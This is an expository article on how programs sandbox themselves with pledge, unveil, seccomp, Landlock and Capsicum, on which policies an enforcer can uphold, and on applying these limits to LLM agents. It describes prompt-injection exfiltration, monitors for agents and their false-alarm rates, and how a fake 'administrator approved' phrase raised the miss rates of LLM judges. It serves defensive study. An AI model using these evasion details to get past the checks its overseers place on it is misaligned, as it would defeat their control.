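# How Software Limits Itself in Advance, and When Others Must Enforce the Limits

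## What it means for a program to limit itself

In software, self-binding means that a program gives up powers in advance so that it cannot use them later. Programmers more often call this dropping privileges or sandboxing, although one party can also build a sandbox around another party's program. Operating systems have offered special calls for self-binding since 2005, and browsers, network services and small command-line tools use them. Self-binding is now also used with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or email, because nobody can foresee every action that such a model will propose.

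The tool arping, written by Thomas Habets, is a small example of a program that limits itself. It broadcasts a request to find which machine on a local network holds a certain address, and prints the replies. It must first choose a network interface and open a channel for sending raw packets, which usually requires administrator's rights. In the source code of version 2.23, which openSUSE (2022) published in a log of package changes, the program calls `pledge("stdio tty", "")` after this set-up and just before the main loop. It does this only on OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system whose developers put security first. After the call, it can use what it already has open, operate the terminal, and do very little else.

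Suppose that someone on the network sends a malformed reply, and a bug in the code that reads replies lets the sender take over the running program. Version 2.23 fixed a similar bug, in which the older code read one type of packet without first checking that enough data had arrived. The intruder wants to copy the user's private keys, but "stdio" does not cover opening new files, as *Dropping privileges* (2022) notes. Neither word in the call covers starting another program or making a new network connection. The intruder can still print nonsense, make the tool exit with the wrong status, and use whatever the tool left open. In arping that includes the packet channel, so the intruder could still send packets to the local network.

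A running program is a process, which consists of the code and its own stretch of memory. A process can do arithmetic on its own, but to reach a disk or a network card it must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel carries out the request or refuses it. When a process opens a file or a connection, the kernel returns a number, called a file descriptor, which the process then uses to refer to that file or connection. According to OpenBSD's manual page *PLEDGE(2)*, the "stdio" promise covers memory management, timers and actions on descriptors that are already open. If a process attempts anything outside its promises, the kernel usually kills it with a signal that it cannot catch.

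The packets that arping reads are untrusted input, meaning data that an attacker may have written or altered. *Dropping privileges* recommends treating almost all input as untrusted. Anderson, in *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques*, mentions the `file` command, which guesses a file's type. Its parsing code needed security patches in 2014.

Ordinary Unix permissions are little help here, because their designers wanted to protect users from one another. A process normally runs with all the rights of the user who started it. An OpenBSD developer's 2023 essay, *Privilege drop, privilege separation, and restricted-service operating mode in OpenBSD*, gives the example of `ping`, which tests whether another machine responds. Without further limits, `ping` could read the user's private keys, connect to any host on the internet, run other programs and access the graphics card. It needs only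 to write to the terminal and exchange one kind of packet. The principle of least privilege is that a program should hold only the powers its task requires, and self-binding is a way for the program to give up the rest.

### The three roles

Arping's limit involved three parties. Habets wrote the policy, which defines what the program may do. It is an allowlist, which forbids everything it does not list (a denylist forbids only what it lists). The kernel is the enforcer, which checks each action against the policy and blocks any that the policy forbids. The bound party is the running process, including any intruder who has taken it over.

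Seccomp, an older Linux mechanism, divides the work in the same way. Responding to a question in OpenBSD's slides on pledge about who watches the watcher in seccomp, Kees Cook (2015) wrote in *evolution of seccomp* that the kernel does, as it always has, and that programs using seccomp define their filters in their own code. Limits can also come from outside the program. A launcher such as systemd, which starts services on many Linux machines, can install a filter for a program that has none of its own, and an administrator can write a policy for a whole machine.

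Salaün, who designed a newer Linux mechanism called Landlock, thinks developers are better placed to write the policy for their own program. He argues in *Landlock* that policies written separately from the program are unnecessarily broad and fall out of step with the software. On OpenBSD, for example, `ping` keeps the power to look up host names only when the user's options call for it. This takes its developer a few lines of code, and a fixed policy from outside would miss the distinction. Being close to the code doesn't guarantee a narrow policy, though. The web page *Pledge*, a critical history of the OpenBSD call, describes the limits on Firefox there as allowing pretty much everything. Policies tend to be too broad whoever writes them because, as Anderson observes, developers notice a missing permission, which breaks something, sooner than a superfluous one.

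All of this assumes that the developer means well but the program is fallible. The code starts out doing what its developer intended, but it may later stop doing so because of a bug, hostile input or an output that nobody predicted. Salaün says explicitly that any initially trusted software can become malicious once an attacker has compromised it. A language model can go wrong without an attacker, for example by proposing to delete a directory that the user wanted to keep.

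Self-binding stops being useful when this assumption fails. Malware would leave out the call to pledge, and Cook points out that the kernel will still run a program that has not pledged. A user who distrusts the developer needs external enforcement, meaning limits set and upheld by a party other than the program or its developer.

### What makes a binding real

The call to pledge in arping hinders the intruder because it meets three conditions: it takes effect before the danger arrives, the program cannot undo it, and something the program cannot alter checks each action. A comment in the source code saying that arping never opens private keys would not have hindered the intruder.

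The first condition is that the program must limit itself before an intruder takes it over, because an intruder who controls a process that has not yet called pledge will prevent the call. Most programs can set the limit between a set-up phase, before they handle untrusted input, and a working phase after it. In slides from 2015, OpenBSD reported from a comparison of 500 programs that they need a wide range of system calls during initialisation and a narrower one in the main loop. Sometimes the developer has to move code to separate the two phases. In the 1990s Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder, changed `ping` so that it opened its network socket first, then gave up its administrator's rights, and only then read its command-line options. *Privilege drop* explains that the order matters because, when a program runs with more rights than the person who started it, even the options are untrusted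 data. A policy that an outsider attaches from the start cannot remove rights after set-up in this way, since it has to keep allowing everything that set-up needs.

The second condition is irreversibility. Later calls to pledge can remove more powers but cannot restore any already removed. Anderson objected in 2017 that a process that retained the right to execute other programs could escape its pledge by running one, because the new program started unpledged. OpenBSD's current manual describes a remedy, a second list of promises that the developer can set for programs started later. If the developer leaves that list unset, the new program still starts unpledged, so the objection now applies to careless use of pledge rather than to the mechanism itself.

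A program can also escape its limits between runs. Salaün warns that a sandboxed process that can write to its own configuration file might turn off the sandbox for the next start, and that the kernel may be unable to prevent this because it does not know which files are sensitive. Restarts also weaken the limits, though less severely. According to *Privilege drop*, pledge is valuable partly because a violation kills the process and the attacker gets no second attempt. The essay therefore strongly objects to start-up systems that restart a service whenever it crashes.

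The third condition separates a kernel's check from a check in the program's own code. A developer might route every file access through one function that refuses any path outside a single directory. This catches mistakes and users who type a path leading somewhere else. But the function sits in the same memory as the rest of the process, so an attacker who can run instructions there can jump past it, overwrite the name of the permitted directory, or make the system call directly. The kernel's code and memory lie outside the process, and the attacker's instructions still have to go through the kernel to reach a file.

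The important question is whether the party being limited can alter the check, which depends on who that party is. For example, a harness, the ordinary software around a language model, carries out the actions the model proposes. A check in the harness may be out of the model's reach even though it isn't part of the kernel, as long as none of the model's tools can edit the harness.

Moving the check elsewhere is also not enough if the program being limited can change what is checked. Around 2000, systems such as systrace intercepted each system call, compared its arguments with a policy and then let permitted calls proceed. Anderson describes how a hostile process could defeat the systems that did this checking outside the kernel. The process submitted a permitted file name, waited for the check to begin, and replaced the name in memory before the kernel used it. Copying the name first would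 not have solved this, because another process could move directories or redirect links while the kernel was following the path, so the same name led to a different file. The flaw was the gap between checking a call and carrying it out, which Anderson regards as a limitation of the whole approach that no patch could fix.

A kernel check is far harder to get around than a check inside the process, but a bug in the kernel can still defeat it. OpenBSD 7.9, released in 2026, gave the standard C library a private way to access a few system files, including time-zone data, even under pledge. According to *Pledge*, Alfredo Ortega then found that an attacker with administrator rights could place links in the time-zone directory and reach other files through them.

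Philosophers and economists call this structure precommitment. In Homer's story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would rob him of his reason, so he had his men tie him to the mast, plugged their ears with wax and ordered them to hold their course whatever he did. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) sets out the philosopher Jon Elster's definition. If A is the set of actions that would be open to a person later, and B the set that remains open after the binding act, then B must be a proper subset of A, and the binding act must take less effort and fewer resources than the preferred action would take later without it. A one-line call to pledge fits this definition well. It also meets Elster's requirement that the binding work causally, as a rope does, and not merely as a decision. Verbeek argues instead that a settled plan alone can commit a rational person,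 but an intruder who hijacks a process never made the plan and so isn't committed by it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a 1978 article excerpted in *the multiple self*, pictured a smoker as two people, of whom the wayward one needs only occasional control to spoil the other's plan. An attacker likewise needs to succeed only once. Schelling also observed, as Partisan Review (1984) reported, that law and society generally withhold help from people who want to bind themselves, whereas a kernel routinely helps programs do so. According to *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter by Elster, people bind themselves against passion, changing preferences and inconsistency over time, whereas arping has no preferences to change and the danger is that an attacker takes it over.

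### From seccomp to Landlock

Andrea Arcangeli's seccomp entered Linux in March 2005. It originally allowed a process only four system calls, which let it read from and write to file descriptors it already had open, return from a signal handler, and exit. A process that entered this mode could never leave it. The policy was clear and strong, but very few programs could do useful work under it. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's Chrome browser needed more than a thousand lines of security-critical assembly code to run under it, mainly because a separate trusted process had to make the other calls for the browser. In 2012 Linux developers proposed filters, small programs that let developers choose which calls to permit, and these became the usual way to use seccomp.

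Capsicum, which its designers presented in 2010 and FreeBSD adopted, limits a process by the resources it holds rather than by a list of system calls. Once a process enters the sandbox, it can reach only what its open descriptors give it access to.

Before creating pledge, OpenBSD's developers confined the `file` command with systrace in 2015, but the result was so painful to maintain that it lasted only half a year. De Raadt also disliked Linux's filters, objecting that "you need to write a program to observe your program". In July 2015 he proposed a call named tame, with a short list of broad categories, and renamed it pledge a month later. It shipped in OpenBSD 5.9 in 2016. In less than a year pledge covered nearly all of OpenBSD's base system, where systrace had gained only one regular user over the decades. In 2017 Anderson called pledge a feature for catching unskilled adversaries,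 because a program that needs to write one private file must keep permission to write any file its user can write. OpenBSD answered this with unveil, which restricts a process to named parts of the file system. Beck presented it in 2018 in *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*, when about 40 programs already used it. Firefox on OpenBSD has used it by default since December 2019.

Linux had no comparable way for an ordinary program to restrict its own access to files until Landlock arrived in Linux 5.13 in 2021. An administrator had to configure the older access-control systems, and seccomp filters could inspect a system call's raw arguments but not the file they referred to. Any process can use Landlock without special rights, and later versions added its first controls over network connections.

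## Deciding which failures a self-imposed limit can prevent

In all the mechanisms from seccomp to Landlock, the kernel checks a program's requests as they arrive. These checks cannot prevent some failures, however carefully a developer writes the policy, so it makes sense to identify those failures before choosing a mechanism.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies an enforcer can uphold by observing a program's steps and halting the program when it is about to break the policy. Kernels and firewalls usually work this way. So do reference monitors, which are enforcers that see every action, cannot be altered by the program, and are small enough to verify. The analysis excludes compilers because they read the code in advance and can draw conclusions about everything the program might do.

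### What an enforcer can judge from one run

Schneider treats a run of a program as a sequence of actions. If arping sends a request, reads a reply and prints a line, its run is "send, read, print". A run can be infinite, as with a server that never stops. A program corresponds to the set of all runs it could produce. A security policy, in the broadest sense, is a test that such a set passes or fails.

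An enforcer can observe only the run in progress, so it can enforce a policy only if each run can be judged separately. A program complies with such a policy if P(σ) is true for every run σ it could produce, where P(σ) means that σ is acceptable.

The enforcer also cannot see the future. Suppose a policy requires a program to close every file it opens. The run "open" breaks this policy, and the longer run "open, close" satisfies it. When the program asks to open a file, the enforcer has no good answer. If it refuses, it prevents an acceptable run, and if it agrees, the program may crash before closing the file. A halting enforcer can therefore handle only policies under which a bad beginning stays bad. Schneider states this as a prefix condition. In slightly simplified notation, where τ is any finite run and τσ is that run followed by any continuation σ, it reads:

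∀τ: ¬P(τ) ⇒ (∀σ: ¬P(τσ))

Once a run is unacceptable, every continuation of it is unacceptable too, so every beginning of an acceptable run must be acceptable. The enforcer must also be able to reject an unacceptable run after a finite time. So if P(σ) is false for a run σ, there must be some i for which the first i steps of σ already fail the test.

Policies that meet all of these conditions are safety properties. Informally, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing would occur at an identifiable moment and nothing afterwards could repair it. One example is "Arping never opens a new file after set-up."

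Whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the program did earlier. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may read files and send messages, but may not send anything after it has read a file. The enforcer only has to record whether a read has occurred, and it halts the program at the first send after that. Pledge has a similar effect in arping, which can open files before it calls pledge but is killed if it tries to open one afterward.

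Some safety properties are still unenforceable. Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a shared resource, such as a printer. It is easy to identify when the rule has been broken, but an enforcer can't prevent this because it can't stop time. A rule that counts the program's steps instead of seconds is enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps, though the person may still be left waiting for the printer. Schneider also warns that a ban on sending works only if the policy's author has identified every way the program could send.

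### Good outcomes and secrets

A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that a server answers a request. However long the server has been silent, it could still answer, so no finite run proves that it has failed. In symbols, every beginning has some acceptable continuation:

∀τ ∃σ: P(τσ)

If a policy requires something to happen eventually, the enforcer never reaches a moment when it should step in. Schneider imagines a seller whom a customer has already paid. A policy can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can obey it by doing nothing. Developers often replace "eventually" with a deadline, which helps only partly. A kernel can kill an image converter still running after thirty seconds, which frees the processor for other work, but the user still doesn't get the converted image.

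Halting also fails to enforce secrecy, but for a different reason. Suppose a program reads a secret digit, 7, and prints 7. It may have copied the secret, or it may print 7 every time. Finding out requires comparing this run with others in which the secret was different, but the enforcer can observe only this one. The rule that a secret must not influence an output, known as an information-flow policy, therefore depends on the whole set of runs, and Schneider concludes that no halting enforcer can uphold exactly this rule. Halting can even leak the secret, because if an enforcer stops the program only when the secret is 7, anyone who sees it stop learns the digit.

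In practice, enforcers that protect secrets apply a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, even though it also stops some harmless programs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents such an enforcer for agents that run shell commands. In its example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to an outside website. The agent then copies a company's inventory, which the user has marked as sensitive, into the report. When the agent repeats the same upload command, the enforcer refuses it because the sensitive label has travelled with the data. The enforcer cannot track what a script does with data inside the script's own memory. If the script reads one file and then writes another, the enforcer treats the second file as containing data from the first.

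On two collections of recorded agent runs, Tether stopped all 344 attacks whose steps it could trace. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. In 17 of those, a command such as a search through every folder had opened secret files in passing, and Tether blocked what the agent did next. Stopping these harmless runs is a small drawback given the protection, but the 344 attacks don't include those that worked through background services or databases, or those that broke no rule about the movement of data.

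### Enforcers that hold actions back

Halting a program is a crude response. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked what an enforcer could achieve if it could also edit the program's actions. Their edit automaton can suppress an action, insert one of its own, or stop the program. They require that the resulting actions obey the policy, and that if the program was already obeying it, any edits preserve the meaning of its actions.

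The extra powers matter only if the enforcer may delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if an edit automaton must pass on each acceptable action before it receives the next one, and the program could attempt any sequence of actions, the automaton can enforce only safety properties, just like an enforcer that can only halt the program. If it may wait, it can enforce any property of finite runs by holding back actions until the sequence so far is acceptable and then releasing them together.

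They illustrate this with a market in which customers take apples and pay for them. Doing one without the other breaks the policy, but the order doesn't matter. A halting enforcer can't handle the first action correctly, because allowing it risks a violation and stopping the program blocks a purchase that might have been valid. The edit automaton withholds the first action and releases both together once the second arrives. If the customer never pays, no apples leave the stall. Even this stronger enforcer can only prevent half a transaction; it cannot complete the purchase if the program never performs the second action.

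Many actions also cannot be delayed. A program that requests a file's contents, for example, usually needs them before it can continue. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents that send email and make payments, and considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation comes, but a gate that must approve or refuse each payment immediately cannot, because it has no way to take back money already sent.

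A developer who wants the stronger guarantee therefore has to keep actions reversible for a while, such as by saving emails as drafts or queuing payments until the evening. Tether does something similar for shell commands by running each one on a disposable copy of the file system and intercepting its network requests. It applies the changes only if the policy permits everything it observed. Even with these measures, an edit automaton can't enforce information-flow policies, because it still checks one run at a time.

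### Leaks through channels that nobody intended

Even a strict ban on sending data covers only the channels that the policy's author thought of. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's service program and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Some of the leaks the paper lists are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read. A less obvious one is the bill, because the program can encode information in the amount it charges.

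Others use features that nobody designed for communication. If a system prevents two programs from opening the same file at once, the service can hold a file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and the owner's program can read the signal by repeatedly trying to open the file. The service can also alternate between heavy and light computing, which another program on the machine can detect as changes in speed. Lampson called signalling through the machine's load a covert channel, and security researchers now use the term for the file method as well. His surest remedy was to forbid the confined program to call any other program, including the operating system, but he thought this quite impractical. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

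An easier remedy is to accept some leakage and limit its speed. Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a second, a program needs just over four minutes to leak a 256-bit encryption key, and about a year to leak a four-megabyte photograph.

For agents, the intended channels are usually the bigger worry. An assistant allowed to read private documents and send email can put the documents in an email. An attacker can cause this by prompt injection, which means placing text in data the agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven attacks on real agents, including one that extracted data through Microsoft's Copilot, and classifies most of them as failures to control the flow of information.

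### The worst permitted sequence

Schneider's analysis implies that someone choosing a limit should look for the most harmful sequence of actions the policy still permits. Let harm(σ) be the damage done by a run σ. If the enforcer works and sees every relevant action, the damage cannot exceed the largest value of harm(σ) among all runs for which P(σ) is true. This bound does not depend on how likely a run is, so it is the same for a bug that occurs once in a million runs and an attacker who tries every day.

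Suppose a program pays invoices under a policy that refuses any payment above $5,000. The payment service or the harness has to enforce this policy, because the kernel handles bytes going to a network connection, not sums of money. An intruder who wants $50,000 can make ten payments of $5,000, each of which passes the check. Unless something else limits the number of payments, the only ceiling on the total is the account balance.

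The remedy is a policy that also limits the day's total. Let S be the amount the program has sent so far today, starting at zero, and let the daily limit be $8,000. The enforcer permits a payment of v dollars only if v ≤ 5,000 and S + v ≤ 8,000, and then adds v to S. The intruder's first $5,000 goes through, but the enforcer refuses a second $5,000 because the total would reach $10,000. The intruder can still take another $3,000, so the worst loss for the day is $8,000 instead of $50,000. "The total never exceeds $8,000" is a safety property, and the enforcer needs to store only S to enforce it.

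A developer writing such a policy, or a language model drafting limits for its own task, has to decide what the counter covers. Ray uses a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, which suits an assistant that pays a few known suppliers. But if the cap is $5,000 per recipient and the intruder can name ten recipients, the possible loss is $50,000 again. A daily cap also resets each day, so a theft that nobody notices for ten days can reach ten times the limit. The program must not be able to change the counter or the clock, and the counter has to keep its value through a restart. The enforcer should also count each payment when it is sent, because several more could go out before the bank confirms the first.

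Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its router, the software that sent orders to the market, ran old code that no longer counted the shares bought. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the router split customers' orders into smaller ones, and the old code had originally used the count to stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code. In 2012 a technician forgot to copy new software to one of eight servers, and incoming orders triggered the old code there. The router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes for 212 customer orders.

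Knight did have limits. One capped the price of an order relative to the market, but it did not apply to these orders, and even if it had, it would not have restricted their number. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. By the time they stopped the router, the firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

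Agents need totals and histories for the same reason, but a survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), found that the leading run-time monitors give guarantees for only one step or a short series of steps. A policy that covers a longer history needs a reliable record of it. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five general rules, such as that an approval must come before any deletion. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection and 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor in effect flagged every risky kind of action, and on banking tasks it flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

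The researchers got better results from rules that checked where a piece of data, such as a payee's account, had come from. But an attacker could defeat a simple version of this check by planting a single line in the record, which worked in at least 94% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The check withstood this attack once it tied each payee to the specific lookup that had produced it.

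### Limits on actions and judgements of content

A limit can restrict whom an assistant writes to and how often, but it can't ensure that a permitted message is true, wise or kind. An email that gives a client the wrong delivery date passes the same checks as one that gives the right date. Lampson noticed a similar gap in 1973. He wrote that a service might not only leak data but also fail to perform as advertised, and that he knew of no general technical remedy for the second problem short of certifying the program. The customer can at least show a wrong result as evidence, he added, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace.

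Developers can use a second language model to judge the text, which may well be worthwhile, but it doesn't give the same assurance as an exact check. Ray contrasts the cap on transfers, which a counter can enforce exactly, with a rule against emailing personal information to strangers, which depends on a judge that makes mistakes. If a judge misses a fraction β of violations and an attacker makes H independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a miss rate of 1% and a hundred attempts, this is about 63%. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly point out that when an enforcer is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%.

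A stricter judge also blocks more legitimate work. Ray tested 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attackers' goals. When Ray set one of the better judges to miss at most 10% of the attacks, it missed 1% and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. When the target was 5%, the calibration set every judge to block everything, partly because 35 examples are too few to support a finer setting. Adding a short phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate of eight of eleven judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Such a phrase has no effect on a counter of dollars, but no such counter exists for harmful wording, so a human reviewer or someone else outside the program may have to handle it.

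### Sorting the failures of two programs

When the SEC (2013) announced its settlement with Knight, it criticised the firm for listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked instead of asking how the router might malfunction. A developer can avoid this mistake by listing possible failures first, then checking each against the worst sequence of actions the policy permits.

The image converter in the table below opens one input file for reading and one output file for writing, then gives up the ability to open other files, start programs or use the network. Each picture gets a new process, which the kernel kills after thirty seconds. The email assistant works through a harness that lets it read the user's mailbox and send up to twenty messages a day to addresses on the user's list. It has no tool for deleting mail.

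| Program | Possible failure | Effect of the limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image converter | A malicious picture takes over the process, which then tries to copy the user's private keys | Blocked | The process cannot open any more files |
| Image converter | The process tries to send the picture to a stranger | Blocked | It cannot use the network |
| Image converter | Part of an earlier user's picture turns up in the output | Blocked | The new process holds nothing from earlier pictures |
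| Image converter | The process signals details of the picture to another program by varying the load on the processor | Reduced | Thirty seconds is enough for only a small amount of data |
| Image converter | The process gets stuck in a loop | Reduced | The kernel frees the processor, but the user gets no picture |
| Image converter | The colours come out wrong | Untouched | The process may write any data to the output file |
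| Image converter | The output file contains an attack on the program that will display it | Untouched | The process may write any data to the output file |
| Email assistant | A prompt injection tells it to forward private mail to the attacker | Blocked | The attacker's address is not on the list |
| Email assistant | It decides to empty the mailbox | Blocked | It has no tool for deleting mail |
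| Email assistant | It sends the same message over and over | Reduced | The harness stops it after twenty messages a day |
| Email assistant | It sends a confidential contract to the wrong colleague | Reduced | Only people on the list can receive it |
| Email assistant | It gives a client a false delivery date, or insults them | Untouched | The client is on the list, and the policy does not cover the text |
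| Email assistant | It never answers an urgent message | Untouched | No limit can make it act |

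## Choosing a kernel mechanism: seccomp, pledge and unveil, Capsicum, Landlock

The operating system largely determines which mechanism a developer can use. Linux has seccomp and Landlock, OpenBSD has pledge and unveil, and FreeBSD has Capsicum. These mechanisms differ in what a policy can express, so a limit that takes two lines of code on one system may require the developer to split the program in two on another.

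A decompressor that unpacks the archive `photos.zip` into `/home/ana/downloads/out` shows these differences well. After opening the archive, it has to read it, create subdirectories and files in `out`, write to those files, allocate memory and print error messages. It doesn't need to use the network, run other programs or access files anywhere else. It can't open its output files in advance, as an image converter can with its single output file, because it learns their names only from the archive.

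An archive from a stranger can do harm in two ways, and a good policy prevents both. It may exploit a bug in the decompression code to let the attacker take over the process. It may also contain a file with a name such as `../../.profile`, where each `..` means "go up one directory". A decompressor that doesn't check file names would then overwrite a script that runs when Ana logs in, even if the attacker hasn't taken over the process.

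To judge whether a mechanism can do this, a developer needs to know what the program declares, when the kernel checks it, what happens after a violation, whether the process can loosen the limit later, and what child processes inherit. Inheritance needs care because Unix programs start other programs in two steps, and some limits last through only the first. A process calls `fork` to copy itself, and the copy, called a child, then usually calls `execve` to replace its own code with the new program.

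### Seccomp

A program gives the kernel a seccomp filter written in BPF, a restricted language originally designed to filter network packets. The kernel runs the filter before each system call and acts on the result.

The filter receives the call's number, an identifier for the processor architecture, and the arguments as raw numbers. When the decompressor calls `write(1, buffer, 4096)` to send 4,096 bytes to descriptor 1, the filter receives the number for `write`, along with 1, a memory address and 4096. It can check that the descriptor is 1, but it can't check the bytes, because BPF can't read the memory at that address. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction protects filters from the kind of attack that defeated systrace.

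The same restriction makes the decompressor hard to confine. The process creates a file by calling `openat` with the address of the file's name in memory. The filter receives the address but can't read the name, so it can't distinguish `out/beach.jpg` from `/home/ana/.profile` and has to allow both or neither. Forbidding the older call `open` doesn't help because, as Anderson points out, a process can use `openat` instead.

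One way around this is to move the risky code into a separate process. In *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh ran zlib, a widely used compression library, in a child process under seccomp's original strict mode, which allows only four system calls. An unrestricted parent process sent the child data through one pipe and received the result through another. To extract an archive, the parent would also have to create the files, so it would need to reject names that begin with `/` or contain `..`. Kelly and Fuh warn that the parent should distrust everything the child returns, because an attacker who controls the child can alter a text before compressing it or send back data designed to hijack the parent.

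They did not have to change zlib, but they built it into the program and wrote a simple memory allocator for it, because loading shared libraries and allocating memory normally require system calls that strict mode forbids. They also assume that the library is faulty rather than malicious. A malicious library can run code before the program's main function starts, open a file, and later use the file's descriptor to leak data.

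Seccomp also offers a less drastic arrangement, in which the filter refers a call to a supervising process. The supervisor reads the file name, opens the file itself if it lies inside `out`, and places the new descriptor in the decompressor. It must copy the name into its own memory before checking it and then use that copy. If it let the original call continue, an intruder could swap the name after the check. In plain words instead of BPF, the policy would be roughly:

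```text
if the architecture is not 64-bit x86             kill the process
if the call is read, write, close, brk or exit    allow it
if the call is openat or mkdirat                  refer it to the supervisor
otherwise                                         kill the process
```

Here `brk` obtains memory and `mkdirat` creates a directory. The first line is necessary because the same number can stand for different calls. On a 64-bit PC, call number 5 normally returns a file's details, but under the older 32-bit convention it opens a file. A filter that allows number 5 without checking the architecture allows both calls. The Linux kernel documentation lists omitting this check as the biggest pitfall in using seccomp.

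Besides killing the process, a filter can respond to a violation by making the call fail with an error, sending the process a signal that it can handle, or logging the call and letting it proceed. If a process has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result. A process cannot remove a filter, but it can add more if the existing ones still allow the call that installs them. Filters persist across `fork` and `execve`.

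This inheritance would be dangerous on its own, because some programs, such as the one that changes passwords, run with administrator's rights no matter who starts them. Without a further rule, a user could install a filter that skipped the call for giving up those rights but reported success, and then start such a program. The program would keep administrator's rights after its developer meant it to give them up. Linux therefore requires an ordinary process to set an attribute called `no_new_privs` before it installs a filter. After that, neither the process nor its children can gain extra rights by starting such a program.

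System call filtering is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a process can reach, and with it the number of kernel bugs that an intruder can exploit. It does this well, but as the kernel's documentation warns, "system call filtering isn't a sandbox". A developer who wants to control access to particular files needs another mechanism as well.

### Pledge

Pledge uses a list of keywords instead of a filter. OpenBSD divides the kernel's services into about three dozen subsystems, and the developer names the ones the program will still need. Besides "stdio", the decompressor needs "wpath" to open files for writing and "cpath" to create them. It doesn't need "rpath", which covers opening files for reading, because the archive is already open.

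The kernel checks each system call against these promises. If the process violates them, the kernel usually kills it with the signal SIGABRT and, where possible, saves a copy of its memory for the developer to examine. If the developer adds the promise "error", the forbidden call fails but the program continues, which also lets an intruder keep trying.

Later calls to pledge can remove promises until none are left. The process can then make no system call except to exit, which is enough for a process that only computes on memory it shares with another process.

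A child created by `fork` keeps its parent's promises. If the developer has set the second list, `execpromises`, it takes effect at `execve`, and the kernel refuses to start any program that would run with another user's rights. If the list isn't set, the new program starts unpledged and, in the words of OpenBSD's *Pledge* manual page, "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". The decompressor doesn't promise "exec", so it can't start other programs.

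A pledge promise can permit more than a developer expects. The promise "unix", for communication between programs on the same machine, lets a process create a socket file at any path, even without "wpath". OpenBSD 7.9 added `__pledge_open`, a private call that the C library uses to open system files. It replaced a wider exception under which, according to the critical history *Pledge*, the kernel let any code in the process open the same files. A process cannot write to a time-zone file opened through the new call or pass the file's descriptor to another process.

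In March 2026, OpenBSD (2026) entirely removed another exception, the promise "tmppath", which had let programs create temporary files in `/tmp` without access to the rest of the file system. De Raadt wrote that he and Bob Beck had invented unveil because they could not extend "tmppath" to other directories, and that "tmppath" had survived only because removing it seemed complicated. A report from David Leadbeater prompted the change, which also fixed a flaw in how the kernel checked paths. Before removing the promise, the developers had to update the 18 outside packages that used it.

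A program that still passes "tmppath" to pledge now gets an error, and the kernel applies no new limit. If the program doesn't check for the error, it runs without the intended protection. The usual replacement is the broader set "rpath wpath cpath", with an unveil call that keeps the program from writing outside `/tmp`.

### Unveil

Pledge alone would not protect Ana's `.profile`, because "wpath" and "cpath" apply to every file that Ana may write. Unveil adds the missing directory. Each call names a path and gives some combination of four permissions: "r" to read, "w" to write, "x" to execute and "c" to create or remove. The first call hides the rest of the file system. The whole policy for the decompressor is then:

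```c
int archive = open("photos.zip", O_RDONLY);
unveil("out", "wc");
pledge("stdio wpath cpath", NULL);
```

A real program would check the result of each call and stop if one failed.

The kernel applies unveil when a process looks up a path, and a violation causes an error instead of killing the process. If an intruder tries to overwrite `.profile`, the pledge promises allow writing but unveil hides the path, so the call fails as though the file did not exist. If the intruder tries to read Ana's private keys, the kernel kills the process because it lacks the "rpath" promise.

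Until the program locks its list of paths, the program or an intruder who controls it can add more. According to OpenBSD's *unveil*, the developer can lock the list by calling unveil with two null arguments or, as here, by calling pledge without the promise "unveil". The decompressor also has to create `out` before it calls unveil. The kernel remembers the directory itself, not just its name, so if `out` is deleted and recreated, the new directory stays hidden.

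A child created by `fork` keeps the restricted view, but a program started with `execve` can see everything again. OpenBSD chose this deliberately because programs misbehave badly when files they rely on disappear. Its manual page calls removing arbitrary parts of the file system from arbitrary programs "a dangerous concept". A developer can therefore pass promises to another program, but not a list of visible paths. If the file restriction has to hold whatever an intruder does, the program should give up the ability to call `execve`.

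### Capsicum

A process normally reaches resources by names that are valid across the whole machine, such as a path, a process ID or a network address. Calling `cap_enter()` puts it in Capsicum's capability mode, where it can no longer use such names to obtain anything new. It can still use its open descriptors and derive others from them, for example by opening a file inside a directory whose descriptor it holds.

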